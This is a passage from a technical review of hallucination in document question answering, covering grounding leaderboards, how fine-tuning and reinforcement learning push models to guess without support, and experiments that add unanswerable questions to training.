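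A model that reasons at length about copper horse armor may list every kind of horse armor it remembers, fail to find copper, and conclude that the item doesn't exist. That conclusion would be reasonable if its memory were complete and up to date. The prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would reduce the denials, though this would be easy to do.

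With one search, thinking made almost no difference on average to how often the models abstained correctly. But the six Qwen3 models did so about 12 points more often with thinking on, and the other seven models about 12 points less often. Because the average predicts very little about any one model, a team deciding whether to switch thinking on would need to test its own model.

### What the public leaderboards count

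Leaderboards cover the large commercial models that RIKER leaves out, but most leaderboards do not measure a fabrication rate. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, gives a model a document, an instruction and a user's request. Judge models first check whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether the document supports the response. In the original version, the judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the score was an average across all three. Using judges from three companies should reduce the effect of any judge's bias toward its own model family.

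The score is therefore the share of responses that are both adequate and supported. Subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because the failures include factually correct responses that don't address the request.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these grounding scores for models released up to late 2025:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
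| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, and Claude's has about three, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. The leaderboard's overall score averages grounding with three other tests, which cover images, facts recalled from memory, and web search. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score, 68.8%, although it scored about five points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. The grounding score, rather than the overall rank, is therefore the one to use when choosing a model for document questions. Google runs the benchmark and its own models lead it, though the original version included judges from other companies.

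Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard that many people cite for hallucination rates. The company has models summarize articles and reports the share of summaries that its own detector scores below 0.5. It separately reports how often each model produced a summary at all. Vectara has since replaced the articles with a larger and harder set, aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so rates from the two versions are not comparable. Neither version has unanswerable questions, so a model could do well by staying close to each article's wording and still invent a date when asked for one that a document doesn't give.

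FaithJudge, the judge that is given human-marked examples for each document, also has a leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. These rates are the shares of responses that the judge flagged, uncorrected for its errors, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 11.9%, but it scored 45.6% on FACTS Grounding, failing more than half of that test. The two tests used different documents, judges and standards for a passing response, and FACTS also fails responses that don't do what the user asked.

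## How training data teaches a model to answer without support

Developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at answering from documents. Fine-tuning can make it worse at this if the training examples require answers that their documents don't contain.

### One faulty example

Suppose a training set includes a library pamphlet, the question "When was the library built?" and the target answer "1931". The person who wrote the answer found the year on the pamphlet's history page, but the software that prepared the training data dropped that page, so the model receives the question and the answer without the evidence.

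Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*, which is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability:

loss = −ln P(target answer | context, question)

Suppose the model initially gives "The pamphlet gives no date" a probability of 60% and "1931" a probability of 1%. If training raises the probability of "1931" to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the probability of the abstention has to fall to 50% or less, even though it was the correct reply to the text the model received. Nothing in that text points to 1931, so the model can reduce the loss only by recalling the year or guessing it.

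One such example does little, but thousands of them train the model to give a plausible answer when the context doesn't contain one. In *answer-only fine-tuning*, no example has abstention as its target, so nothing counteracts this habit. A training set in which every passage contains the answer is less harmful because it doesn't reward guessing, but it still doesn't teach the model what to do when the answer is missing.

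Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, say that a model learns an intelligent "blind guess" from examples it can't solve. This guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss when the model uses it for all those examples, whatever the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it matches the mix of target answers in the examples. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the targets for unfamiliar questions were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new questions that the models couldn't answer, the first model's guesses approached an even split among the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

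They then used trivia questions to test abstention. When they changed the targets of the unfamiliar examples to "I don't know", the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen examples, the model's replies did not depend on how familiar the question was, so the targets have to be on unfamiliar examples for the model to learn when to abstain.

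These experiments used no documents, and "unfamiliar" meant that the model couldn't answer from memory before fine-tuning. The argument about loss should apply equally when the context lacks the answer, but Kang and colleagues did not test that.

A training example can also encourage a model to use its memory even when the passage contains the answer. If the model already knows that the library dates from 1931, it can get a low loss without reading the pamphlet. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which fine-tuning on many answers the model already knew made it rely more on memory and less on the context. General instruction data may have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three such datasets depended on text supplied by the user, and suggested that models may therefore learn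 to give that text less weight.

### How the evidence goes missing

Teams often build training data for RAG by searching for passages to add to existing questions and answers. The answers were not written from those passages, so when the search fails to find support, the model is trained to give an answer that its passages don't support. Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training an LLM for RAG*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on data of this kind. One of the resulting models was asked when England last lost three matches in a row. It answered between 1999 and 2000, but the reference answer was a date in May 2018.

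They repaired the data by having the original model write several answers to each training question, some with the passages and some without. A judge kept an answer that matched the reference, or a refusal if none did. On the question about England, a model trained on the repaired data replied that it would need to review the team's match history. After training on the repaired data, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80.6% of the questions it attempted, compared with 79.2% after training on the original answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80.1% and 75.2%.

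These results are only modest evidence that mismatched passages do harm, because training on the original answers also improved the smaller model, which had started at 75.9%. The clear damage appeared in a test without passages, where accuracy on attempted questions fell from 69.7% to 44.5% after training on the original answers, but only to 65.9% after training on the repaired data. The repair is also too loose for strict grounded question answering, because it keeps an answer that the model wrote from memory if the answer matches the reference, even when the passages don't support it.

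Evidence can also disappear when software shortens a document to fit the model's input limit. If the limit is 1,024 tokens, only about the first page or two of a forty-page report will fit. A question about page 30 then becomes unanswerable, but the training example keeps its original answer. Figures and tables also disappear when software extracts only the text.

Both of these may have happened when Onami and colleagues trained models on JDocQA's extracted text, which lacked the figures and usually stopped at 1,024 tokens. When the answer was in a chart, the example would have trained the model to give a specific answer that the text did not contain. Onami and colleagues did not count such cases, so this is an inference, but it has some support. Their models that accept images scored higher with the relevant figure or table than with a blank image in all four comparisons.

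If the inference is right, some of JDocQA's training examples would have conflicted. The target was "not mentioned in the text" when the whole document left the question unanswered, but it was a specific answer when that answer was in a chart missing from the text. A model given only the text would have had little basis for telling the two cases apart.

Sometimes the context is complete, but the person who wrote the target answer added information that the context doesn't contain. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, using three datasets of conversations in which people discussed a topic with a source text in front of them. They had two linguists label 200 training responses from each dataset.

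| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses: fully unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Human responses: partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Human responses: total | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 after training: total | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA after training: total | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL after training: total | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

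More than 60% of the human responses in each dataset contained something that the source text did not support. GPT-2 and DoHA, a model designed to use source text, had clearly higher rates of unsupported content than the human responses they were trained on. CTRL, designed to stay close to the source, had a much lower rate on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its responses there were supported by the text but unhelpful in the conversation, often because they copied large chunks of it.

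The 60% figure is a poor guide to sets of document questions, because over half of the unsupported material in these conversations was opinions, feelings and personal experiences. These are normal in a chat but rare in answers about a document such as a lease. Dziri and colleagues did not train the same models on a cleaned version of the data, so the audit can't show how much of the models' behaviour came from the data. They suggest several other possible causes, including how the models sampled words.

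### Leaving out the passage on purpose

Some developers deliberately leave the evidence out of training examples. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for fine-tuning a model on a fixed collection, such as a company's own documents. Each training example has a question, several irrelevant passages and an answer with its reasoning. A chosen share also include the passage the answer came from. The rest omit that passage but keep the answer, which the paper describes as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context".

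Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary RAG to taking an open-book exam without studying. Because the model will face questions about the same document collection after training, they want it to learn the material as well as practise finding answers among irrelevant passages. Their tests on three question sets partly support this approach. Accuracy was highest when the source passage appeared in 40% to 100% of training examples, depending on the question set, so leaving it out of some examples sometimes helped.

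In that comparison, however, the passages supplied at test time always included the source passage, so the experiment did not test whether the model would abstain or answer from memory when it was missing. The training examples without the source passage reward answering in that situation, so they seem likely to increase unsupported answers.

RAFT's target answers make this worse because they quote the source passage word for word. One example asks where a hotel company has its head office, and the answer quotes a sentence placing it in Delhi. If the method removes that passage and leaves the answer unchanged, as its description implies, the model learns to produce a quotation from a document it didn't receive. A user could easily take such a quotation as proof that the answer came from the supplied text.

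RAFT could still suit a company whose documents never change and whose users only want the right answer. It is a poor fit for strict grounded question answering. It is also a poor fit for documents that the company updates, because the memorized answers will go out of date.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that including more context in fine-tuning made Qwen3 models more accurate when the context supported the answer, but generally less accurate when the context was absent or conflicted with the correct answer. In strict grounded question answering, lower accuracy when the context conflicts with the correct answer may be welcome, because a model that follows a mistaken document is doing what the user asked.

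### Teaching new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know can damage its memory of other facts. This problem is separate from missing passages, although people often discuss the two together. Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state unfamiliar facts would encourage it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and much of the later work builds on it.

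The researchers used simple questions, such as where a place is located, and supplied no documents. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, to find out which answers it already knew. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. By then, accuracy on the separate questions had fallen from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% when half the facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

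A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted ÷ all training facts)

Fitting an unknown fact therefore did roughly as much harm as fitting a known one did good.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". In the half-and-half set, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Many users would accept losing some correct answers to avoid that many wrong ones.

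Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then asked it about other facts it had known well. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

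They reduced the fall to about 2 points with *self-distillation*. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different words, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

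Kaplan and colleagues then tested three explanations for the damage. The first is imitation. Every training example has an answer, so the model learns to answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. The second is limited capacity, where new facts push out old ones because the model runs short of room. The third is interference, where storing a new fact disturbs similar facts that the model stores in an overlapping way. To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Imitation or limited capacity should cause similar damage with both kinds of name, because both were equally new to the model and came with the same number of facts to store.

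The name-like places did far more damage. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the codes at any scale. In a test with 10,000 facts, they also mixed pieces of code into the names. The more closely the model's internal representation of the new names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
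|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that interference, rather than a simple shortage of capacity, causes most of the forgetting. It doesn't rule out every version of imitation, since a habit of guessing might spread mainly to questions that resemble the training examples. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They did not measure whether the model became more willing to answer questions it had never been able to answer correctly. The blind guess described by Kang and colleagues can explain why a model answers when it doesn't know the answer, even if interference can explain why it forgets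 that Milan is in Italy.

None of these tests supplied a document, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of new knowledge didn't either. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict a fabrication rate in document question answering. In a strict system, a forgotten fact may not matter if the model reads the answer from the document.

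Two practical lessons seem safe to carry over, that fine-tuning should run no longer than necessary and that it should not be used to teach a model facts a document could supply. A training example with a missing passage and an unfamiliar answer is especially suspect, because it rewards guessing and may also interfere with the model's knowledge of other facts. If the passage is present, the model can copy the answer from it, which probably reduces the pressure to memorize, although these experiments did not test that.

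### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can discourage abstention even when every training question is sound. The model writes attempts, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the program often gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else. An abstention then scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the model's expected score whenever the guess has a chance of being correct.

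A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, then a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is zero with no penalty and 50% with a penalty of 1. Kang and colleagues saw this effect in their trivia and multiple-choice tests. When they gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they took away no points for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 60%, it increasingly abstained.

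Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affected abstention in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on solvable competition problems and told them in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, all four models abstained on fewer unanswerable questions in all three test sets. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of the questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and 8% after.

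To counteract this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. It could choose among five kinds of change:

- delete a necessary fact
- make a necessary fact vague, such as replacing a specific set of numbers with "some positive integers"
- add conditions that can't all hold
- ask about something the problem doesn't mention
- remove the question itself

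In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem stated that the integers began with 1, so there were 69 of them and the erased number was 7. With that fact deleted, there could also be 18 integers, from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

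Shi and colleagues checked a sample of 300 problems and judged that o3-mini had altered about 87% of them correctly, so training probably rewarded the model for some abstentions on problems that were still solvable. They verified the 246 problems in their own test set, SUM, by hand.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, where the model earned the point only for answering "I don't know". The table shows results after training without and with this change. The first three rows give the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the other rows give accuracy on solvable mathematics problems.

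| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (abstention) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM (abstention) | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware (abstention) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
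| OlympiadBench (accuracy) | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva (accuracy) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 (accuracy) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models became much better at abstaining. Each of the four models lost an average of 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The largest drop was 10 points, on a test with only 40 problems. Shi and colleagues do not report how much of the lost accuracy came from false abstentions and how much from wrong answers.

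The smallest model barely learned to abstain on mathematics when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% its average abstention rate across the three tests reached about 90%. A 1% share had little effect on any model. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The training problems were all mathematical, but what the models learned transferred to SelfAware's factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the models may have learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question. All 1,032 of the SelfAware questions used were unanswerable, and all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that did this would have scored 100% on SelfAware. Adding ordinary factual questions would have shown whether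 the models were doing this.

Word problems are closer to grounded question answering than trivia is in one respect: each is a short document that should contain everything needed for the answer. Deleting a fact from one is much like removing a page from the pamphlet. But the problems are only a few sentences long, and the model can often discover that a fact is missing by trying to calculate the answer, which it can't do with a long document.

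In a closer comparison, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026, *EchoSpec*) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and rewarded it only for matching the reference answers to answerable questions. They then tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs, although the prompt always allowed it to abstain.

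Some of the lost abstention may have had little value. Every model Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was in the collection. The original model therefore abstained on many questions whose evidence was in the collection, although its search may sometimes have missed it.

Adding unanswerable questions is also less dependable for models that search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 10%, 20% or 30% of a search model's training questions unanswerable. When they trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, it refused 6%, 29% and 52% of the questions in ordinary test sets, respectively. Its accuracy was 31% when trained with 30% unanswerable questions, compared with 47% when trained with none. When they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching and reasoning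 from a stronger model, it refused fewer than 2% of the test questions at every share. A team could therefore start experimenting with the 10% that worked well in mathematics, but would have to measure the effect on its own model.

### Auditing an existing training set

A team can look for these faults before training. As with a test set, the most important rule is to inspect each example exactly as the model will receive it. Someone who checks the original PDF will see the chart that is missing from the model's input and wrongly pass the example.

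The audit by Dziri and colleagues is a useful model for the labelling. Two linguists labelled a small sample, and trained online workers then labelled 4,000 responses from one dataset. On that dataset, the linguists' agreement was 0.89 and the workers' was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The workers labelled 74% of responses as unsupported and the linguists 62%, so the result depends somewhat on who does the labelling.

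For document questions, an audit could go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of about 200 examples. Add extra examples from groups that are likely to have problems, such as shortened documents, pages with figures and questions with passages added by a search, but leave these out of the overall estimate.
2. Have two people label whether the context is sufficient to answer the question, without seeing the target answer. Knowing the answer makes it easy to read it into a vague passage.
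3. Show them the target and have them mark every part of it that the context does not support. The context may support one date while the target gives another, or the target may add a detail from elsewhere.
4. Check the abstention targets too. An example that teaches the model to decline when the answer is on the page is also faulty.
5. Record the cause of each fault, because one mistake in the software may account for hundreds of them.

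If 20 of the 200 random examples have unsupported targets, the true share in the training set is probably between 7% and 15%. In a set of 50,000 examples, even the low end of that range is 3,500 examples, too many to find by hand. An automatic sufficiency rater can sort the full set, and people can check some of the examples it passes and some it flags.

The right correction depends on what went wrong.

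| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| The search missed a passage that exists | Repair: add the passage |
| The software cut off the relevant page | Repair: select the relevant pages or raise the length limit |
| The answer is in a figure or table | Repair: supply the image or an accurate transcription |
| The target adds an outside fact to a supported answer | Repair: delete the addition |
| The context lacks the answer, and real users will face similar gaps | Relabel: make abstention the target |
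| The question is unclear, or the labelers can't agree | Drop the example |

Repair is usually best when the answer exists and the live system can supply it. If the live system can't read charts, adding them to the training data would prepare the model for a context it will never receive. Examples whose answers depend on charts should instead have abstention as their target.

Relabeling takes little effort, but if done carelessly it can teach the model to decline answerable questions. This can happen if the software relabels an example because the exact string "1931" is missing, even though the pamphlet gives the year in words. Relabeling thousands of examples also changes the share of training examples that abstain, so the team should record the new share before training.

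Dropping examples removes the reward for guessing, but it does not show the model how to abstain. It can also skew the training set, for example by removing most of the questions about tables.

For reinforcement learning, the audit also has to cover the scoring program. The team can test it with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention for a few answerable and unanswerable questions. If the abstention never scores higher than the wrong answer, training will favour guessing, no matter how clean the documents are.

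## What happened when unanswerable questions were added to training

The obvious remedy for fine-tuning only on answerable questions is to add unanswerable ones and train the model to abstain on them. A proper test needs three versions of one model: the untuned original, one fine-tuned only on answerable questions, and one fine-tuned on a mix of both kinds. Comparing the mixed version with the answer-only version shows the effect of adding unanswerable questions, while comparing it with the original shows whether fine-tuning on the mix was better than not fine-tuning at all. Few experiments include all three versions, and some results that seem to conflict come from different comparisons.

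### Japanese public documents

Onami and colleagues tried this remedy on JDocQA, their dataset of 11,600 questions, of which the paper's table lists 1,788 as unanswerable. They fine-tuned nine text models, ranging from 336 million to 13 billion parameters, once on all the training questions and once without the unanswerable ones. They did not report scores for the models before fine-tuning, so the only baseline is the models trained without unanswerable questions.

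Six models had a higher average score on the full test set when their training included unanswerable questions, and three had a lower one. Onami and colleagues report only percentages, but we can calculate counts from them for three of the four question types: yes/no, factoid (which ask for a name or other fact) and numerical. They scored each model on all the test questions and again without the unanswerable ones. StableLM-Instruct, trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, scored 72.78% and 76.02% on yes/no questions, which correspond to 123 of 169 and 111 of 146. It must therefore have been right on 12 of the 23 unanswerable yes/no questions.

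The same subtraction for the other two types gives totals of 59 unanswerable and 496 answerable questions. The last two columns of the table were inferred this way and are not published figures. Each cell shows the result without unanswerable questions in training, then the result with them.

| Model | Average score, all types | Unanswerable right, of 59 (inferred) | Answerable right, of 496 (inferred) |
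|---|---|---|---|
| rinna gpt2-medium | 17.81 → 19.41 | 0 → 14 | 125 → 115 |
| rinna gpt-1B | 17.59 → 20.46 | 0 → 13 | 109 → 115 |
| rinna bi-4B-8k | 23.01 → 23.02 | 0 → 27 | 151 → 116 |
| OpenCALM-7B | 16.95 → 18.33 | 0 → 16 | 98 → 100 |
| weblab-10B | 17.96 → 16.94 | 0 → 15 | 116 → 102 |
| PLaMo-13B | 21.11 → 20.33 | 0 → 27 | 147 → 99 |
| StableLM-Base | 25.68 → 29.71 | 0 → 29 | 172 → 162 |
| StableLM-Instruct | 26.25 → 29.56 | 0 → 29 | 180 → 165 |
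| Llama2-7B | 28.25 → 27.01 | 0 → 25 | 179 → 148 |

After unanswerable questions were added to training, all nine models did better on unanswerable questions, but seven did worse on answerable ones. The drop in correct answers varied widely, even between models with similar gains. StableLM-Instruct gained 29 correct abstentions and lost 15 correct answers, while PLaMo-13B gained 27 and lost 48.

The paper names OpenCALM-7B, weblab-10B and Llama2-7B as the models that did not benefit, but this list doesn't match its scores on either the test set or the validation set. OpenCALM-7B improved and PLaMo-13B got worse on the test set, while only weblab-10B got worse on the validation set. PLaMo-13B rose by almost four points on the validation set and fell by almost one on the test set, so small differences in the averages probably mean little.

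### Why the zeros say little about hallucination

The column of zeros does not prove that answer-only models never abstain, because Onami and colleagues scored these three question types by exact match, after removing trivial differences such as punctuation. For an unanswerable question, the only reply counted as correct was a fixed Japanese phrase meaning "not mentioned in the text". A model that had never seen the phrase in training had almost no chance of producing it word for word. If it had replied "the pamphlet gives no date", it would have scored zero, just as if it had invented a date.

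The same calculation gives 0 of 59 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Onami and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. GPT-4 very probably declined at least a few of these questions in its own words.

The answer-only models may well have fabricated answers nearly every time, since their training never rewarded abstaining, but we can't tell from these scores. The scores are more informative for models that learned the phrase. StableLM-Instruct was trained to use it but missed 30 of the 59 unanswerable questions, so it probably still fabricated answers to about half of them.

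Open-ended questions, about half the dataset, have a related problem. Onami and colleagues scored them with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the reference answer. A correct abstention matches its reference completely, while even a good free-form answer usually matches only partly. A model can therefore raise its score by learning the abstention phrase, without improving its other answers. StableLM-Instruct's open-ended score rose from 20.34 to 24.75 on all questions, but only from 23.69 to 24.40 on the answerable ones.

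The scores also don't show false abstentions, where a model declines a question the document answers. Onami and colleagues report that most of the models trained on the mix replied "not mentioned" to around 20% of questions or more. The dataset's table lists only about 15% of questions as unanswerable. In the recovered counts, StableLM-Instruct identified only about half of those. If its open-ended replies followed the same pattern, more than half of its abstentions were false. It still lost few correct answers, presumably because it would have answered many of the wrongly declined questions incorrectly anyway.

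Onami and colleagues also trained a model that accepts images. Adding unanswerable questions raised its average from 23.13 to 26.92 with a blank image and from 25.01 to 27.44 with an image of the page. With a cropped image of the relevant figure or table, the average fell from 29.00 to 27.87. That last comparison looks unreliable because, by the same arithmetic, the version trained without unanswerable questions produced the fixed phrase correctly 32 times out of 59, which suggests an error in the paper's table.

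Onami and colleagues commissioned a human evaluation on 100 open-ended questions, but it covered only models trained with the unanswerable questions. Including the answer-only model could have settled how often each version made things up. They do give direct evidence of the effect for one question, where the answer-only model invents an answer and the model trained with unanswerable questions correctly abstains.

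### More abstentions and more wrong answers

Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on three versions of the training data, with much less encouraging results. They used 2,000 training examples from each of two multi-hop datasets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The first version kept all the original answers. The second replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 randomly chosen examples, and the third did the same in 400 examples that their automatic rater had labelled insufficient.

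They tested each version on 500 questions per dataset, with a language model sorting the replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Version | MuSiQue: correct | Abstains | Wrong | HotpotQA: correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Answer-only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
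| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets produced slightly more abstentions than answer-only fine-tuning, but it also produced more wrong answers, which the targets were meant to reduce. On MuSiQue, the version trained on insufficient contexts gave 42 fewer correct answers than the answer-only version but only 11 more abstentions, so it gave 31 more wrong answers. It also abstained far less than the untuned model and was wrong far more often.

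According to the paper's introduction, adding unanswerable questions to training made the model abstain more often but give fewer correct answers. That is true compared with answer-only fine-tuning. However, the appendix shows that none of the fine-tuned versions abstained as often as the original model.

One likely reason is that most of the examples with insufficient context still had specific answers as their targets. Joren and colleagues report that only 44% of examples in the HotpotQA set they trained on had sufficient context. A sample of 2,000 would therefore contain about 1,120 with insufficient context. Changing 400 of those leaves about 720 that train the model to answer without support. The random version is worse because about 176 of its 400 changed examples would have had sufficient context, which taught the model to decline questions it should answer. The experiment is therefore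 a poor test of training on data in which every target fits its context, though it fairly tests adding some abstentions to ordinary data.

The training was also light. Joren and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They made at most two passes through the data with 16 examples per update, or no more than 250 updates. They report that training was not smooth and that different checkpoints (saved copies of the model) gave very different results.

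They then compared the copies of the model saved after one and two passes through the training data, and kept the one with the higher share of correct answers. Every test question had a reference answer, so abstaining never counted as correct, which favoured copies that rarely abstained. For HotpotQA, they drew the training and test questions from the same development set, so some questions may appear in both.

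The "wrong" column counts incorrect answers, not unsupported ones. A fact recalled from memory counts as correct even when the context doesn't contain it, and a wrong answer may come from misreading a context that does. Joren and colleagues did not break down the fine-tuned models' results by whether the context was sufficient, so the experiment doesn't provide a fabrication rate. It does show that adding abstentions to training data can produce a model that is wrong more often.

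### Recipes with a few percent of unanswerable examples

Developers of working systems have often included a small share of unanswerable examples in a larger training mix. *ChatQA* (Liu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of NVIDIA models that answer questions about documents in conversation. Annotators wrote 7,000 dialogues about 7,000 documents, with an average of five questions and answers each, and marked every part of the document relevant to each question. Deleting those parts produced another 1,500 exchanges, in which the target response was an apology and a statement that the context did not contain the answer. These unanswerable exchanges made up about 4% of the exchanges in the dataset.

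Liu and colleagues varied the number of unanswerable training questions and measured the effect on two conversational datasets, QuAC and DoQA. The table gives results for the model built on Llama 2 70B. Any attempt to answer an answerable question counts as a success, even if the answer is wrong.

| Unanswerable examples | QuAC: correct abstention | QuAC: attempts answerable | DoQA: correct abstention | DoQA: attempts answerable |
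|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75.1% | 86.7% | 64.5% | 81.3% |
| 1,500 | 77.7% | 83.9% | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| 2,500 | 73.8% | 83.9% | 66.5% | 79.3% |

Adding more unanswerable questions did not reliably improve results. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 examples raised correct abstention by two to four points and lowered attempts by about the same amount. With 2,500 examples, correct abstention was lower than with 1,500 on both datasets. The differences are small enough that a second training run might change the order.

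Liu and colleagues conclude that a small number of unanswerable examples greatly improves a model's handling of such questions, but their experiment can't establish this because they never tested a model trained without the 1,500 unanswerable examples. Even that model would have seen other unanswerable questions, since the training data also included SQuAD 2.0. When they removed the whole set of human-written dialogues, scores on QuAC and DoQA fell sharply, but this removed thousands of answerable examples as well as the unanswerable ones.

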